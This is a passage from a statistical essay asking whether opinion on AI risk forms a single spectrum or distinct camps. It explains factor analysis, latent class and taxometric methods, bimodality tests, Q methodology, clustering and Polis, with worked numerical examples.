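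Four statements are too few to estimate two factors without such extra assumptions, because they supply only six correlations and two unrestricted factors have seven unknowns. Five statements supply ten correlations for nine unknowns, which is just enough to test the two-factor model. Three statements are too few to test even a one-factor model.

### Statements worded in opposite directions

Reversing the wording of two statements in the original table changes the sign of their loadings, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the second statement now says that a superintelligent AI would do what its makers intend, and the fourth that AI companies need no license, their loadings become −0.7 and −0.5. The first and third statements still correlate positively with each other, as do the second and fourth, but all four correlations between a statement in one pair and a statement in the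 other are now negative.

This is still one factor, though it looks like two opposed bundles of belief. Each tetrad product multiplies either two positive or two negative correlations, so all three products are still 0.168. Scoring the reversed statements backwards, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2, restores the original table. A survey with half its statements from Aaronson's Orthodox column and half from his Reform column would produce two bundles like these even if its respondents formed a smooth spectrum.

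*Positive mental wellbeing or symptoms of depression?* analyzed a questionnaire about feeling well together with one about symptoms of depression. Although the two questionnaires run in opposite directions, a single general factor accounted for at least 80 percent of the variance in the total score.

Reversing the scoring of statements can also create a general factor. Slides from the Personality Project give an example with 24 items arranged like points around a clock face. Neighboring items correlate positively and opposite items negatively, so describing a person takes two independent dimensions. Reversing the scores of 12 items raised the general factor's share of the total from 0.03 to 0.85. Reversing an item moves it to the opposite side of the clock, so reversing the 12 items on one side puts all 24 on the other, where most of them correlate positively.

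The researcher should therefore use each statement's meaning to decide its direction before looking at the answers. This isn't always easy with statements about AI. Support for open-source models, for example, could express a lack of worry about dangerous AI or strong worry about a few companies controlling AI.

### How many factors?

A survey with twenty statements has 190 pairwise correlations, so researchers start with eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variance in the answers lies along one direction, and the directions are ranked from most variance to least. The eigenvalues add up to the number of statements, so their average is always 1. For the original four statements, they are 2.27, 0.72, 0.59 and 0.43.

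Kaiser's rule keeps as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1, which here means one. It would still keep only one after the change from 0.30 to 0.60, because the second eigenvalue is still below 0.8, so the rule can miss a real factor. It can also keep factors that reflect only noise. If 100 people answered twenty statements at random, the largest eigenvalue would typically be about 1.9.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this noise. The researcher either generates random answers with the same numbers of people and statements but no real correlations, or shuffles each column of the actual data. They repeat this many times and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than a threshold set by the corresponding random eigenvalues. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) notes that Horn used their average as the threshold. A stricter version uses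 the 95th percentile. The paper also cites an earlier review that judged the method the most accurate available and found that, when it was wrong, it usually kept too many factors.

Factor analysis needs a lot of people. In simulations where the true number of factors was known, *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) counted the conditions in which parallel analysis found that number at least 95 percent of the time. Parallel analysis met that standard in all 36 conditions with 1,000 people, in 31 with 250, and in only 14 with 100. A survey of 100 AI researchers would fall in the last group.

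The methods can also give very different numbers of factors. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) applied several to one large set of measurements of computer programs. Parallel analysis gave 21 factors and Kaiser's rule gave 5. The scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues in which one looks for a bend, was consistent with anything from 2 to 7, and the number expected from theory was 6. A claim that opinion on AI has exactly two dimensions should therefore come with the results for one and three dimensions.

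### Five-point answers

Most surveys offer only a few answers, which weakens correlations. Two people who both choose "agree" may differ a lot in how strongly they agree. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.56, and a survey allows only "agree" or "disagree", with half the people on each side. If the underlying opinions follow bell curves, the correlation between the recorded answers will be about 0.38. Offering five options weakens the correlation less, but lopsided answers weaken it more. Statements can even seem to form a factor of their own simply because nearly everyone accepts them.

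A polychoric correlation estimates what the correlation between two questions would have been if the answers had not been sorted into categories. It assumes that each answer reflects a continuous opinion divided at certain thresholds, estimates those thresholds from how many people chose each option, and then finds the correlation that best accounts for the combinations of answers. When each question has two options, it is called a tetrachoric correlation. In an example from Revelle's *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2024), using tetrachoric correlations raises the average correlation among nine yes-or-no questions about impulsivity from 0.11 to 0.19. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), a survey of awareness, attitudes and trust, used polychoric correlations together with parallel analysis.

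The usual version of factor analysis assumes that the hidden opinions follow a bell curve, which has a single peak. This assumption is convenient, but awkward when the question is whether opinion has one peak or two.

### A general factor beside narrower ones

Opinions about AI might share a general factor and also have narrower factors for particular subjects. The bifactor model allows both. It treats each answer as the sum of the general factor times the statement's loading on it, one narrow factor times the statement's loading on that factor, and a part unique to that statement.

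Revelle and Wilt (2012), in *On when a factor is a general factor*, work through an example with nine items in three groups. In a survey on AI risk, the groups could be three statements about takeoff, three about misuse and three about regulation. All nine statements have a loading of 0.5 on the general factor. Each group also has its own narrow factor, with loadings of 0.5 for takeoff, 0.4 for misuse and 0.3 for regulation. Statements from different groups share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two statements about takeoff also share a narrow factor, which raises their correlation to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Two statements about misuse correlate at 0.41, and two about regulation at 0.34.

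Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

The general loadings add up to 4.5, and 4.5² is 20.25. The variance of the total is 30, which is the sum of every entry in the nine-by-nine correlation table, including the 1s on the diagonal. So ωₕ = 20.25/30, or about two-thirds.

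Quicker methods mislead. When Revelle and Wilt treated the first extracted factor as the general factor, they got 0.77 instead of two-thirds, because that factor had absorbed part of the narrow ones. They recommend extracting several factors and allowing them to correlate, then looking for one factor behind those correlations. In the example, the factors for takeoff and misuse correlate at 0.55, which is again the product of two loadings, in this case the loadings of those two factors on the general factor.

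A good fit doesn't show whether there is a general factor, because any set of two or more factors can be rotated into a different set that fits equally well. The Personality Project's textbook demonstrates this with eight body measurements. In one solution, the factors are overall size and a contrast between height and width. After a rotation of 33 degrees, they are lankiness and stockiness. Similarly, "overall worry about AI, plus a contrast between technical and social dangers" could describe the same result as "technical worry and social worry". The correlations between technical and social statements are more informative. If they are near zero, the two sets of answers share almost no variation that a general factor could explain.

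### What would count as a good general factor?

Revelle and Wilt say at least half of a test's variance should come from its general factor. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* likewise treats 0.50 as the minimum for omega hierarchical and 0.75 as better. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses 0.80 as the threshold for treating a questionnaire as essentially one-dimensional, but calls this a rule of thumb.

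Omega hierarchical should be read alongside a second measure because it rises with the number of statements. It is 0.75 for the original four statements, although they share nothing except the one factor, and 0.86 when four more with the same loadings are added. Explained common variance avoids this problem by leaving out the part of the answers that is peculiar to each statement. It is the sum of the squared general loadings divided by the sum of all the squared loadings. In the nine-statement example it is 2.25/3.75, or 0.60, which is below the minimum of 0.70 used in the study of cardiac distress.

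A good general factor for opinion on AI risk would have an omega hierarchical of at least 0.75 and an explained common variance of at least 0.70. Nearly all the statements would load on it in the direction their meaning predicts, and it would appear again among new respondents. The general factor would fail if it accounted for less than half of the common variance, or if the statements on whole subjects, such as regulation, barely loaded on it. Weibel guessed that a general factor would emerge, but only weakly, which would fall between these two outcomes.

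Two common arguments should carry little weight: that a factor "explains" a large share of the variance, and that a bifactor model fits better than its rivals. *Factor Analysis* cites simulations in which a few factors easily explained 40 or 50 percent of the variance in data that no factor model had generated. Strauss and Preacher write in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure* that bifactor models are well known to come out as the best fit too often.

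### How a questionnaire can create a factor

Near-duplicate statements are the simplest way to produce a misleading factor. If a survey asks both whether AI companies should need a license and whether governments should license AI companies, the answers will correlate strongly whatever else people believe. This could raise the correlation from 0.30 to 0.60 in the earlier table, and the second factor would then reflect a repeated question. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that overlapping content, parallel wording and placing related questions next to each other can all produce factors that look more meaningful than they are. Shuffling the statements helps with the placement problem.

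Some people tend to agree with any statement, and this habit is more dangerous because it affects every answer. Suppose twenty statements about AI have nothing in common except this habit, and each loads 0.4 on it. Every correlation between them will be only 0.16, but omega hierarchical will be 0.79, enough to pass the test for a good general factor. If worry means agreeing with ten of the statements and disagreeing with the other ten, the habit raises the worry score on one half and lowers it on the other, so its effect on the total cancels out.

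When a list mixes positively and negatively phrased statements, people may respond to the phrasing itself. The GHQ-12, a twelve-question test of mental distress, is a well-known example. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* describes models with a general factor and separate factors for positively and negatively phrased questions. The two phrasing factors could easily be mistaken for two kinds of distress. Even with those factors included, one study put omega hierarchical, the share of variance in total scores due to the general factor, at 0.81.

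Finally, researchers often keep statements because they correlate. The *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* (2025), which measures the culture of physics departments, removed questions until every remaining one belonged to a factor. This makes sense when building a measuring instrument, and according to Revelle, much of test theory has been about making a test's questions agree with one another. But if someone wrote forty statements about AI and kept only the fifteen that correlated best, they would be almost guaranteed to find a general factor, because they would have discarded the best evidence against it.

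## Does a strong general factor rule out two camps?

A strong general factor does not rule out two camps, because two sharply separated camps can produce exactly the same correlations as a smooth spectrum, and therefore the same general factor. Weibel was right to expect a good general factor if opinion on AI risk forms a single spectrum, but finding one would not show that it does.

### How two camps make one factor

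The psychologist Meehl worked out why in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* (1965). He wanted to know whether psychiatric patients included a hidden type that no single symptom could identify. He noted that proposing an "ideology" in politics raises the same logical problem.

The argument assumes that answers are independent within each camp. Once you know someone's camp, their answer to one statement doesn't help you predict their answer to another. A camp in this strict sense is a latent class, which is an unobserved group whose members all have the same probability of agreeing with a given statement.

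Suppose the first camp holds a share p of the population and the second holds the rest, 1 − p. On statements 1 and 2, the first camp's average answers are a₁ and a₂, and the second camp's are b₁ and b₂. The covariance of two statements is the average of the product of their answers, minus the product of their averages. (Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation.)

- Because answers are independent within a camp, the average product is a₁a₂ in the first camp and b₁b₂ in the second. Over everyone it is pa₁a₂ + (1 − p)b₁b₂.
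- The overall averages are pa₁ + (1 − p)b₁ and pa₂ + (1 − p)b₂.
- Multiplying these two averages together and subtracting the result from the average product leaves p(1 − p)(a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

The last bracket factorizes, so

covariance = p(1 − p) × (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂)

This is a product of one number for statement 1 and one number for statement 2, which is just what the one-factor model predicts. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of the answers to statement i, its loading is

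λᵢ = √[p(1 − p)] × (aᵢ − bᵢ) / sᵢ

The tetrad products are therefore equal, and the data pass Spearman's check. For example, the four statements with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 could come from two equal camps whose average answers are 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 standard deviations apart. The factor in that population takes only two values, one for each camp.

### More camps, more factors

With three camps there are usually two factors. Each camp's average answers can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per statement. Two points lie on a line, three lie on a plane, and in general K points fit into K − 1 dimensions. Since all the covariance comes from the differences between camps, K − 1 factors are enough to account for it. Fewer are enough if the points line up, as they would if three camps differed only in their overall level of worry.

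Conversely, at least when answers are continuous, any set of correlations that K − 1 factors can produce can also come from some set of K latent classes. Average answers can't distinguish the two models either, because the factor model can match any averages. Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, credit the result to David Bartholomew's 1987 book on latent variable models, and also cite Molenaar and von Eye (1994), in *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables*. Lubke and Neale warn that a researcher studying a population of six classes will probably get a five-factor solution that fits well. If Ngo's five clusters of alignment researchers were strict camps, a factor analysis could produce four dimensions of opinion and no clusters.

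In one real survey, a single factor reflected three groups of people who filled in the form in different ways. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, asked 548 people how accurately seven made-up adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on an index where 1 is the maximum. But a model with three latent classes fitted the full answers far better. About half the people scattered their answers, 41 percent mostly chose "very inaccurate", and 8 percent mostly stayed at the midpoint.

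The same people also rated themselves on real adjectives related to extraversion, such as "talkative" and "bold". This time the one-factor model fitted better than the three-class model, after allowing for the number of quantities each model estimated. The three-class model divided people into high, moderate and low extraversion, which are slices of a spectrum.

### Eight statements, two explanations

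Suppose a survey has eight yes-or-no statements, one for each of Aaronson's contrasts, all worded so that "yes" is the more worried answer. Half the people say yes to each statement, and the answers to any two statements have a correlation of one third.

The first eigenvalue is 1 + 7 × ⅓ = 3.33 out of 8, and the other seven are 0.67 each. Every loading is 0.577, the square root of one third. Omega hierarchical is 0.80, and the explained common variance is 1. By the standards in the previous section, this is a good general factor. The following two populations would both produce it.

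The first example has two equal camps. Members of the worried camp say yes to each statement with probability 0.789, and members of the other camp with probability 0.211. The difference is 0.577, so the covariance between any two statements is ½ × ½ × 0.577² = 0.083. A yes-or-no answer that splits people evenly has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.083/0.25, or one third.

In the second, worry follows a bell curve. A person's hidden opinion on each statement is √½ × F + √½ × e, where F is their general level of worry and e is a separate bell-shaped quantity for that statement. They say yes if the sum is above zero. This makes a person's chance of saying yes equal to their percentile: someone more worried than 30 percent of the population says yes to each statement 30 percent of the time. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12, or 0.083. This is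 also the covariance of any two answers, so the correlation is again one third.

The two populations differ in the number of statements each person says yes to. In the world of two camps, the chance that a worried person says yes to six particular statements and no to the other two is 0.789⁶ × 0.211² = 0.0107. There are 28 ways to choose the two, so the chance that a worried person says yes to exactly six statements is 30.1 percent. For a member of the other camp it is 0.2 percent, and the average of the two is 15.1 percent.

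The calculation for the spectrum is simpler. It uses nine random numbers between 0 and 1, one for the person's percentile and one for each of the eight statements. The person says yes to every statement whose number is below their percentile. Since the percentile is equally likely to have any rank among the nine numbers, every score from 0 to 8 has a probability of one ninth.

| Statements agreed with | Two camps | Spectrum | Odds from one such person |
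|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 11.1% | 1.5 to 1 for the spectrum |
| 1 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 1.4 to 1 for camps |
| 2 | 15.1% | 11.1% | 1.4 to 1 for camps |
| 3 | 8.6% | 11.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the spectrum |
| 4 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 2.1 to 1 for the spectrum |
| 5 | 8.6% | 11.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the spectrum |
| 6 | 15.1% | 11.1% | 1.4 to 1 for camps |
| 7 | 16.0% | 11.1% | 1.4 to 1 for camps |
| 8 | 7.5% | 11.1% | 1.5 to 1 for the spectrum |

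No factor analysis of the correlations could tell these populations apart. The correlations depend only on how much people's chances of saying yes vary, and that amount is the same in both populations, even though the chances take only two values in one and cover the whole range in the other.

### How many people would it take?

Weibel's six-to-two split favors camps over a spectrum by only about 1.4 to 1. A four-to-four split would be stronger evidence, favoring the spectrum by about 2 to 1. Taking the same side on all eight contrasts would also favor the spectrum. Members of these camps disagree with their own camp on about one statement in five, so it is fairly rare for them to agree with it all eight times, whereas people at the far ends of a spectrum hardly ever switch sides.

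If the camps are real, each respondent multiplies the odds in favor of two camps by about 1.07 on average, so it takes about 43 people to move from even odds to 20 to 1. If the spectrum is real, it takes about 41 people to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the spectrum. Roughly one sample in ten of that size would point to the wrong model, but with 200 respondents the risk would be well under 1 percent.

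The individual answers contain information that can distinguish two camps from a spectrum, but a table of correlations leaves it out. The one-factor and two-class models are therefore no longer statistically equivalent when they are fitted to the answers themselves. Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011) showed in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* that if continuous answers come from one factor with a bell-shaped distribution, the best-fitting two-class model underestimates the covariances between those answers.

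Adding up the answers without weighting them can hide camps, however. McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, simulated 100 people in two equal groups answering 20 yes-or-no items. On ten items, one group said yes with probability 0.81 and the other with probability 0.19. On the other ten, both groups answered at random. One general factor accounted for the covariances satisfactorily. When McDonald weighted the items based on their loadings, the scores fell into two clearly separated groups, but in the plain totals the groups overlapped considerably. Plain totals from a survey about AI would blur camps in the same way if everyone answered many of the statements at random or for reasons unrelated to worry.

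### What remains inside each group

The two models also predict different correlations among similar people. Meehl reasoned that if camps are the only reason two answers correlate, the correlation should disappear in a sample from one camp and be strongest in a sample split evenly between the two camps.

To see this in the example, pick any two of the eight statements and sort people by how many of the other six they agree with. (Sorting by all eight would distort the result, because among people with the same total, a yes to one statement leaves fewer yeses for the rest.) The correlation between the two chosen statements within each group would be:

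| Agreement with the other six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Spectrum | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If there are two camps, almost everyone who agrees with none of the other six statements comes from one camp, and almost everyone who agrees with all six comes from the other, so within each of these groups, answers barely correlate. People who agree with three of the six are an even mixture of the camps, and their answers show the full correlation of one third. If views form a spectrum, people with the same score still differ a little in how worried they are, which in this example produces the same small correlation at every score.

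Checking this prediction takes more respondents than checking the one about scores. If there were two camps, only about 9 percent of respondents would agree with exactly three of the other six statements. In a survey of 200, that is 19 people, far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.33 from one of 0.11. Averaging the results over all 28 pairs of statements helps, but most of the evidence for each pair would come from the same people.

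### Why real opinion is harder to read

The figure of 40 to 45 respondents applies only if opinion follows one of two models whose parameters are known in advance. Real camps are unlikely to be so uniform. Yudkowsky and someone who puts P(doom) at 60 percent might belong to the same camp but differ a lot in how often they give the worried answer.

Suppose members of one camp vary evenly in their chance of saying yes, from 7 to 37 percent, and members of the other from 63 to 93 percent. A wide gap still separates the camps, and every correlation is still one third. But now 8.0 percent of people score four, and the most common scores, one and seven, have only 14.2 percent each. It would take about 130 respondents rather than 43 to favor these camps over the spectrum by 20 to 1. If the camps widened until they touched, they would become the spectrum. *A conceptual and psychometric framework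 for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) accordingly treats being a category as a matter of degree.

Camps may also be very unequal in size. If the worried camp in the original example held only 10 percent of people, then among 200 respondents we would expect about five people to score 5, six to score 6, six to score 7 and three to score 8. The scores technically have a second peak, but a few people answering differently would erase it. The worried camp would look like the tail of a lopsided spectrum.

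A lopsided spectrum can also look like camps. Most people might think the risk from AI is small, with steadily fewer people holding each higher estimate, up to near-certainty of doom. Lubke and Neale caution that software fitting a bell curve to each class may add classes to account for a shape like this. It could report a large class of unworried people and a small class of doomers, even though there is no gap between them.

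Even two clear peaks in the scores do not prove that there are two camps. If the general factor in the bell-curve model were stronger, so that the statements correlated at 0.59 instead of one third, about 25 percent of people would score zero, another 25 percent would score eight, and only 6 percent would score four. Worry itself would still have a single peak in the middle. When eight questions are nearly the same and none allows a mild answer, mildly worried people score near one end and mildly unworried people near the other.

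Two camps can't reproduce the flat distribution of scores in the example, but five can. Suppose five groups make up 12, 24, 28, 24 and 12 percent of the population, and their members agree with each statement 5, 23, 50, 77 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. Apart from rounding, every possible pattern of answers to the eight statements is then as common as it would be on the spectrum. No analysis of those answers could distinguish the five groups from a spectrum, however many people took part. One could reject the five groups only by asking more questions or because a spectrum is a simpler description. Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) argue in *Kinds versus continua* that the two hypotheses are neither mutually exclusive nor the only options. A trait may be continuous for some people and categorical for others.

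Finally, the way a survey recruits respondents can create the gap it finds. *Categories or dimensions*, a review of studies on autism, ADHD and language disorders, warns about recruiting patients and healthy people separately and then analyzing them as one sample. People in between are likely to be missing, so even a trait that varies continuously may appear to come in two kinds. Pooling survey answers from readers of an AI safety forum and members of a group that campaigns against AI regulation would run the same risk.

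## Which tests separate groups of people from a spectrum?

Several tests can tell camps from a spectrum because they use individual answers, not just the correlations between them. They look for two peaks in the scores, compare models of how the answers arose, or check how statements relate among people with similar views. All of them can give wrong results, most often because lopsided opinion looks like two camps. Two other popular methods, clustering and Q methodology, will sort almost any population into groups, so they can't test whether the groups exist.

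### Two peaks in the scores

If there are well-separated camps, people's scores should be bimodal, with two peaks and a valley between them. A histogram is a poor guide to this because small samples always have chance bumps. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) proposes a test based on the cumulative curve, which gives the share of people at or below each score. This curve gets steeper up to a peak and flatter after it, so with two peaks it steepens and flattens twice. The test finds the one-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to the observed one, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

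Chance alone produces some dip, so software compares the sample's dip with those of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, according to R Documentation's *dip.test*. A flat distribution is a strict standard because it is on the border between one peak and two. A significant result indicates at least two peaks, but the result may be insignificant only because too few people answered.

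Survey scores cause a problem for this test because they are whole numbers. In the previous section's example of a spectrum, each score from 0 to 8 was equally common, so the cumulative curve rises in nine steps of one ninth. A smooth curve must be off by at least half a step, so the dip is 1/18, or 0.056. With 200 respondents, a dip above roughly 0.04 is significant, so the test would find more than one peak in a flat spectrum. Adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each score removes the steps. The spectrum's dip is then zero, apart from chance, while the dip for the two camps in the same example is 0.048, which a survey of 200 people would usually detect.

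The bimodality coefficient is quicker to calculate. The formula, from Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, is

BC = (s² + 1) / [k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))]

Here s is skewness, which measures how lopsided the scores are, and n is the number of people. The excess kurtosis, k, is zero for a bell curve and negative when few people are far out in the tails. Two equal peaks make k strongly negative, which raises the coefficient. In a large sample, a bell curve gives 0.333 and a flat distribution gives 0.555. Researchers take values above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks.

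The coefficient is 0.64 for the two camps in the example and 0.565 for the spectrum, so both pass the threshold for two peaks. Skewed answers can cause a larger error. Suppose 60 percent of people choose 1 on a five-point scale, 20 percent choose 2, and 10, 6 and 4 percent choose 3, 4 and 5. These answers have a single peak, but their coefficient is 0.75, higher than for the two camps. The coefficient can also fail to detect camps. If two equal, bell-shaped camps have centers three standard deviations apart, there are a third fewer people in the middle than at the peaks, but the coefficient is only 0.49. The centers would have to be 3.7 standard deviations apart to pass the threshold.

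Pfister and colleagues give a similar example, in which heavily skewed data with one peak have a higher coefficient than nearly identical data with two peaks. They also note that the coefficient has no known distribution, so there is no proper significance test for it. They suggest using it with the dip test and inspecting the data if the two disagree.

Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, compared both measures in 1,760 simulated conditions. They also tested a third method, which fits one bell curve and then two, and keeps whichever fits better after a small penalty for complexity. This third method found two peaks in nearly every distribution. Skew made all three methods more likely to find two peaks. In principle, skew should affect the dip test less, because that test assumes only that the scores have one peak. The dip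 test is therefore the better choice for P(doom), where answers are likely to be skewed.

### Comparing models of the answers

Another approach is to fit different models to everyone's answers. A latent class model represents strict camps, whose members differ only by chance, and a factor model represents a spectrum. A factor mixture model combines the two, with camps whose members also vary along a spectrum. This is probably the most realistic model of camps on AI risk.

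More flexible models always fit better, so researchers need a penalty for flexibility. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of estimated quantities) × ln(number of people)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the answers are under the model. Researchers choose the model with the lowest BIC. Lubke and Neale tested how often this method leads to the right model. For each kind of population, they simulated 100 data sets, with ten continuous answers per person and about 200 people in each class.

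| True population | Distance between camps, in standard deviations | How often BIC picked the true model |
|---|---|---|
| One spectrum | none | 93% |
| Two strict camps | 1.5 | 0% |
| Two strict camps | 3 | 97% |
| Two camps with a spectrum inside each, differing only in their average position on it | 1.5 | 0% |
| The same | 3 | 2% |
| Two camps with a spectrum inside each, also differing on particular statements | 1.5 | 0% |
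| The same | 3 | 100% |

The failures at 1.5 don't matter much here, because two groups that close together would hardly count as camps. Their bell curves add up to what looks like a single bell curve, with no thinly populated region between the groups.

The 2 percent is a more serious problem, because a worried camp and an unworried camp might differ in just this way. On average, the true model improved the first term of the BIC by 79 points over a single spectrum. But it had 21 more quantities to estimate, and with 400 people the BIC penalty for each is ln(400), or about 6 points. The total penalty was 126 points, so the single spectrum scored better by 47. A simpler model, in which the second camp differed only in its average worry, would need just two or three extra quantities and would probably have scored better than the spectrum. A BIC result favoring one spectrum is therefore weak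 evidence unless the researcher also tried a simple two-camp model.

Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of only 2 points per estimated quantity, picked the true model 99 percent of the time in the same case, but only 33 percent of the time when there was a single spectrum.

Accuracy also depends on sample size. For the population in the last row, BIC was right 18 percent of the time with 25 people per camp, 57 percent with 50, 88 percent with 75, and always with 150 or more. These conditions were favorable because the simulated answers met all the models' assumptions.

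The most common mistake is to fit only latent class models. When Lubke and Neale did this with data from one spectrum, three classes fit better than two, and nothing in the output looked wrong. The correct factor model fit better than the three classes by more than 300 points, but a researcher who fitted only class models wouldn't see that. Larger samples made the problem worse because they supported more false classes. A study that reports "three types of attitude to AI" after comparing two, three and four classes has not tested whether attitudes form types or a spectrum.

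### Meehl's methods and the comparison curve

Taxometric methods grew out of Meehl's search for hidden types of patient, or "taxa". One of them, MAXCOV, extends the previous section's check on people with similar scores. It measures the covariance of two answers within each group of people with similar scores. If there are two camps, the covariance should peak in the groups where they mix.

MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut". Take one of the eight statements in the earlier example and score people on the other seven. Then divide them at some score, and subtract the share who say yes to the chosen statement below the cut from the share who say yes above it. Repeating this at every possible cut gives the following differences:

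| Lowest score above the cut | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Spectrum | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A cut in the middle separates the two camps almost cleanly, while any other cut leaves many members of one camp on the wrong side. On the spectrum, no cut is better than another. (If worry and the answers follow bell curves, the line sags in the middle instead of staying flat.)

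*Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* uses MAMBAC with two related procedures, MAXEIG and L-Mode. MAXEIG replaces the covariance of two answers with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of many answers. L-Mode plots the distribution of people's factor scores to check for two peaks.

For decades researchers judged these curves by eye. That is risky because lopsided answers can make a spectrum's curve rise at one end, just as a small camp would. Ruscio and colleagues introduced a remedy in 2007, the comparison curve fit index. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* shows how it works. The researchers simulated two populations of 100,000, one with categories and one without, and gave both the same skewness and correlations as the real data. They drew 100 samples from each population, ran the same procedures on them, and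 measured how far the real curve was from each set of simulated curves:

index = distance from spectrum / (distance from spectrum + distance from camps)

If the real curve is 0.06 away from the simulated spectrum's curve and 0.02 away from the simulated camps' curve, the index is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. Values above 0.55 favor camps, values below 0.45 favor a spectrum, and anything in between is ambiguous. In simulations where the truth was known, averaging the index over several procedures gave the right answer 99.4 percent of the time.

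Psychologists found types less often when they used the index. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues collected 317 findings that used it. About 76 percent favored a spectrum, 17 percent favored a type and 8 percent were ambiguous. Of 185 findings that didn't use the index, 58 percent favored a type. The gap remained after they allowed for differences in subject matter, so they concluded that many of the older types were spurious. For schizotypy, a proneness to odd beliefs and perceptions, 29 of 33 findings without the index favored a type, compared with one of 11 with it.

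Most of these studies were about mental disorders and personality. The studies closest to opinion on AI were in a mixed category that included interest in science, racist attitudes and religious fundamentalism. Taken together, the results in that category clearly favored a spectrum. Fundamentalism may be an exception, since fundamentalists looked like a separate group in more than one sample, but all of those samples came from a single article. A spectrum is therefore a sensible first guess for views on AI risk, though the influence of colleagues could produce gaps in opinion that personality traits don't have.

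Taxometric studies also need large samples. The median among the 502 findings was about 960 people. The methods test for one boundary at a time, so they suit a theory with two camps better than one with five, like Ngo's.

### Q methodology

In 1935, the psychologist William Stephenson proposed correlating people instead of statements. In a Q study, a few dozen people, usually chosen for variety, sort statements from strongest agreement to strongest disagreement. The researcher then runs a factor analysis with people rather than statements as the variables. People who load on the same factor ranked the statements similarly, so each factor represents a shared viewpoint.

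This sounds like a direct search for camps, but a correlation between two people ignores how strongly they hold their views. Suppose two statements express worry about AI and two express the lack of it, and four people answer on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Person | Worry 1 | Worry 2 | No worry 1 | No worry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

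These people are evenly spaced along a spectrum, but the analysis would find two perfectly opposed groups, because persons 1 and 2 correlate at 1, as do persons 3 and 4, while persons 2 and 3 correlate at −1. Many Q studies also require everyone to put the same number of statements at each rank, which removes differences in how strongly people hold their views before the analysis.

Q methodology is good for discovering which combinations of views exist, but it can't show how many people hold each one or whether anyone falls between them.

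### Why clustering proves nothing

Clustering software, which groups people by how similar their answers are, can produce impressive results even when there are no gaps to find.

If you split a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at its average, the upper half averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, and the lower half about −0.8. Describing each person only by the average of their half then accounts for 0.8² = 0.64, or 64 percent, of the variance among people, although no separate groups exist. With a flat distribution, the figure is 75 percent.

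Splitting people into two groups doesn't explain much more of the variance in their scores if there are real camps than if there is a spectrum. In the example with eight statements, a split down the middle accounts for 82 percent of the variance if there are two camps and 74 percent if there is a spectrum, assuming that people who score exactly 4 are divided equally between the groups. Testing whether the groups differ significantly on the statements doesn't help either, because the software formed the groups from those differences.

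A fair test compares the real answers with answers simulated from a spectrum. The simulated answers have the same correlations and the same pattern of missing answers as the real data. The researcher can then cluster both sets in the same way and check whether the real groups are more distinct than the simulated ones.

### How Polis draws its groups

Polis is an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements. Polis then sorts the participants into opinion groups in four steps.

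1. Polis puts the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement. Computational Democracy Project's *Polis Opinion Matrix* notes that most people don't vote on most statements, so the table usually has many gaps.
2. Principal component analysis finds the two directions along which the votes vary most and gives each person a position on a flat map. It resembles factor analysis but doesn't set aside the part of each answer that is peculiar to one statement.
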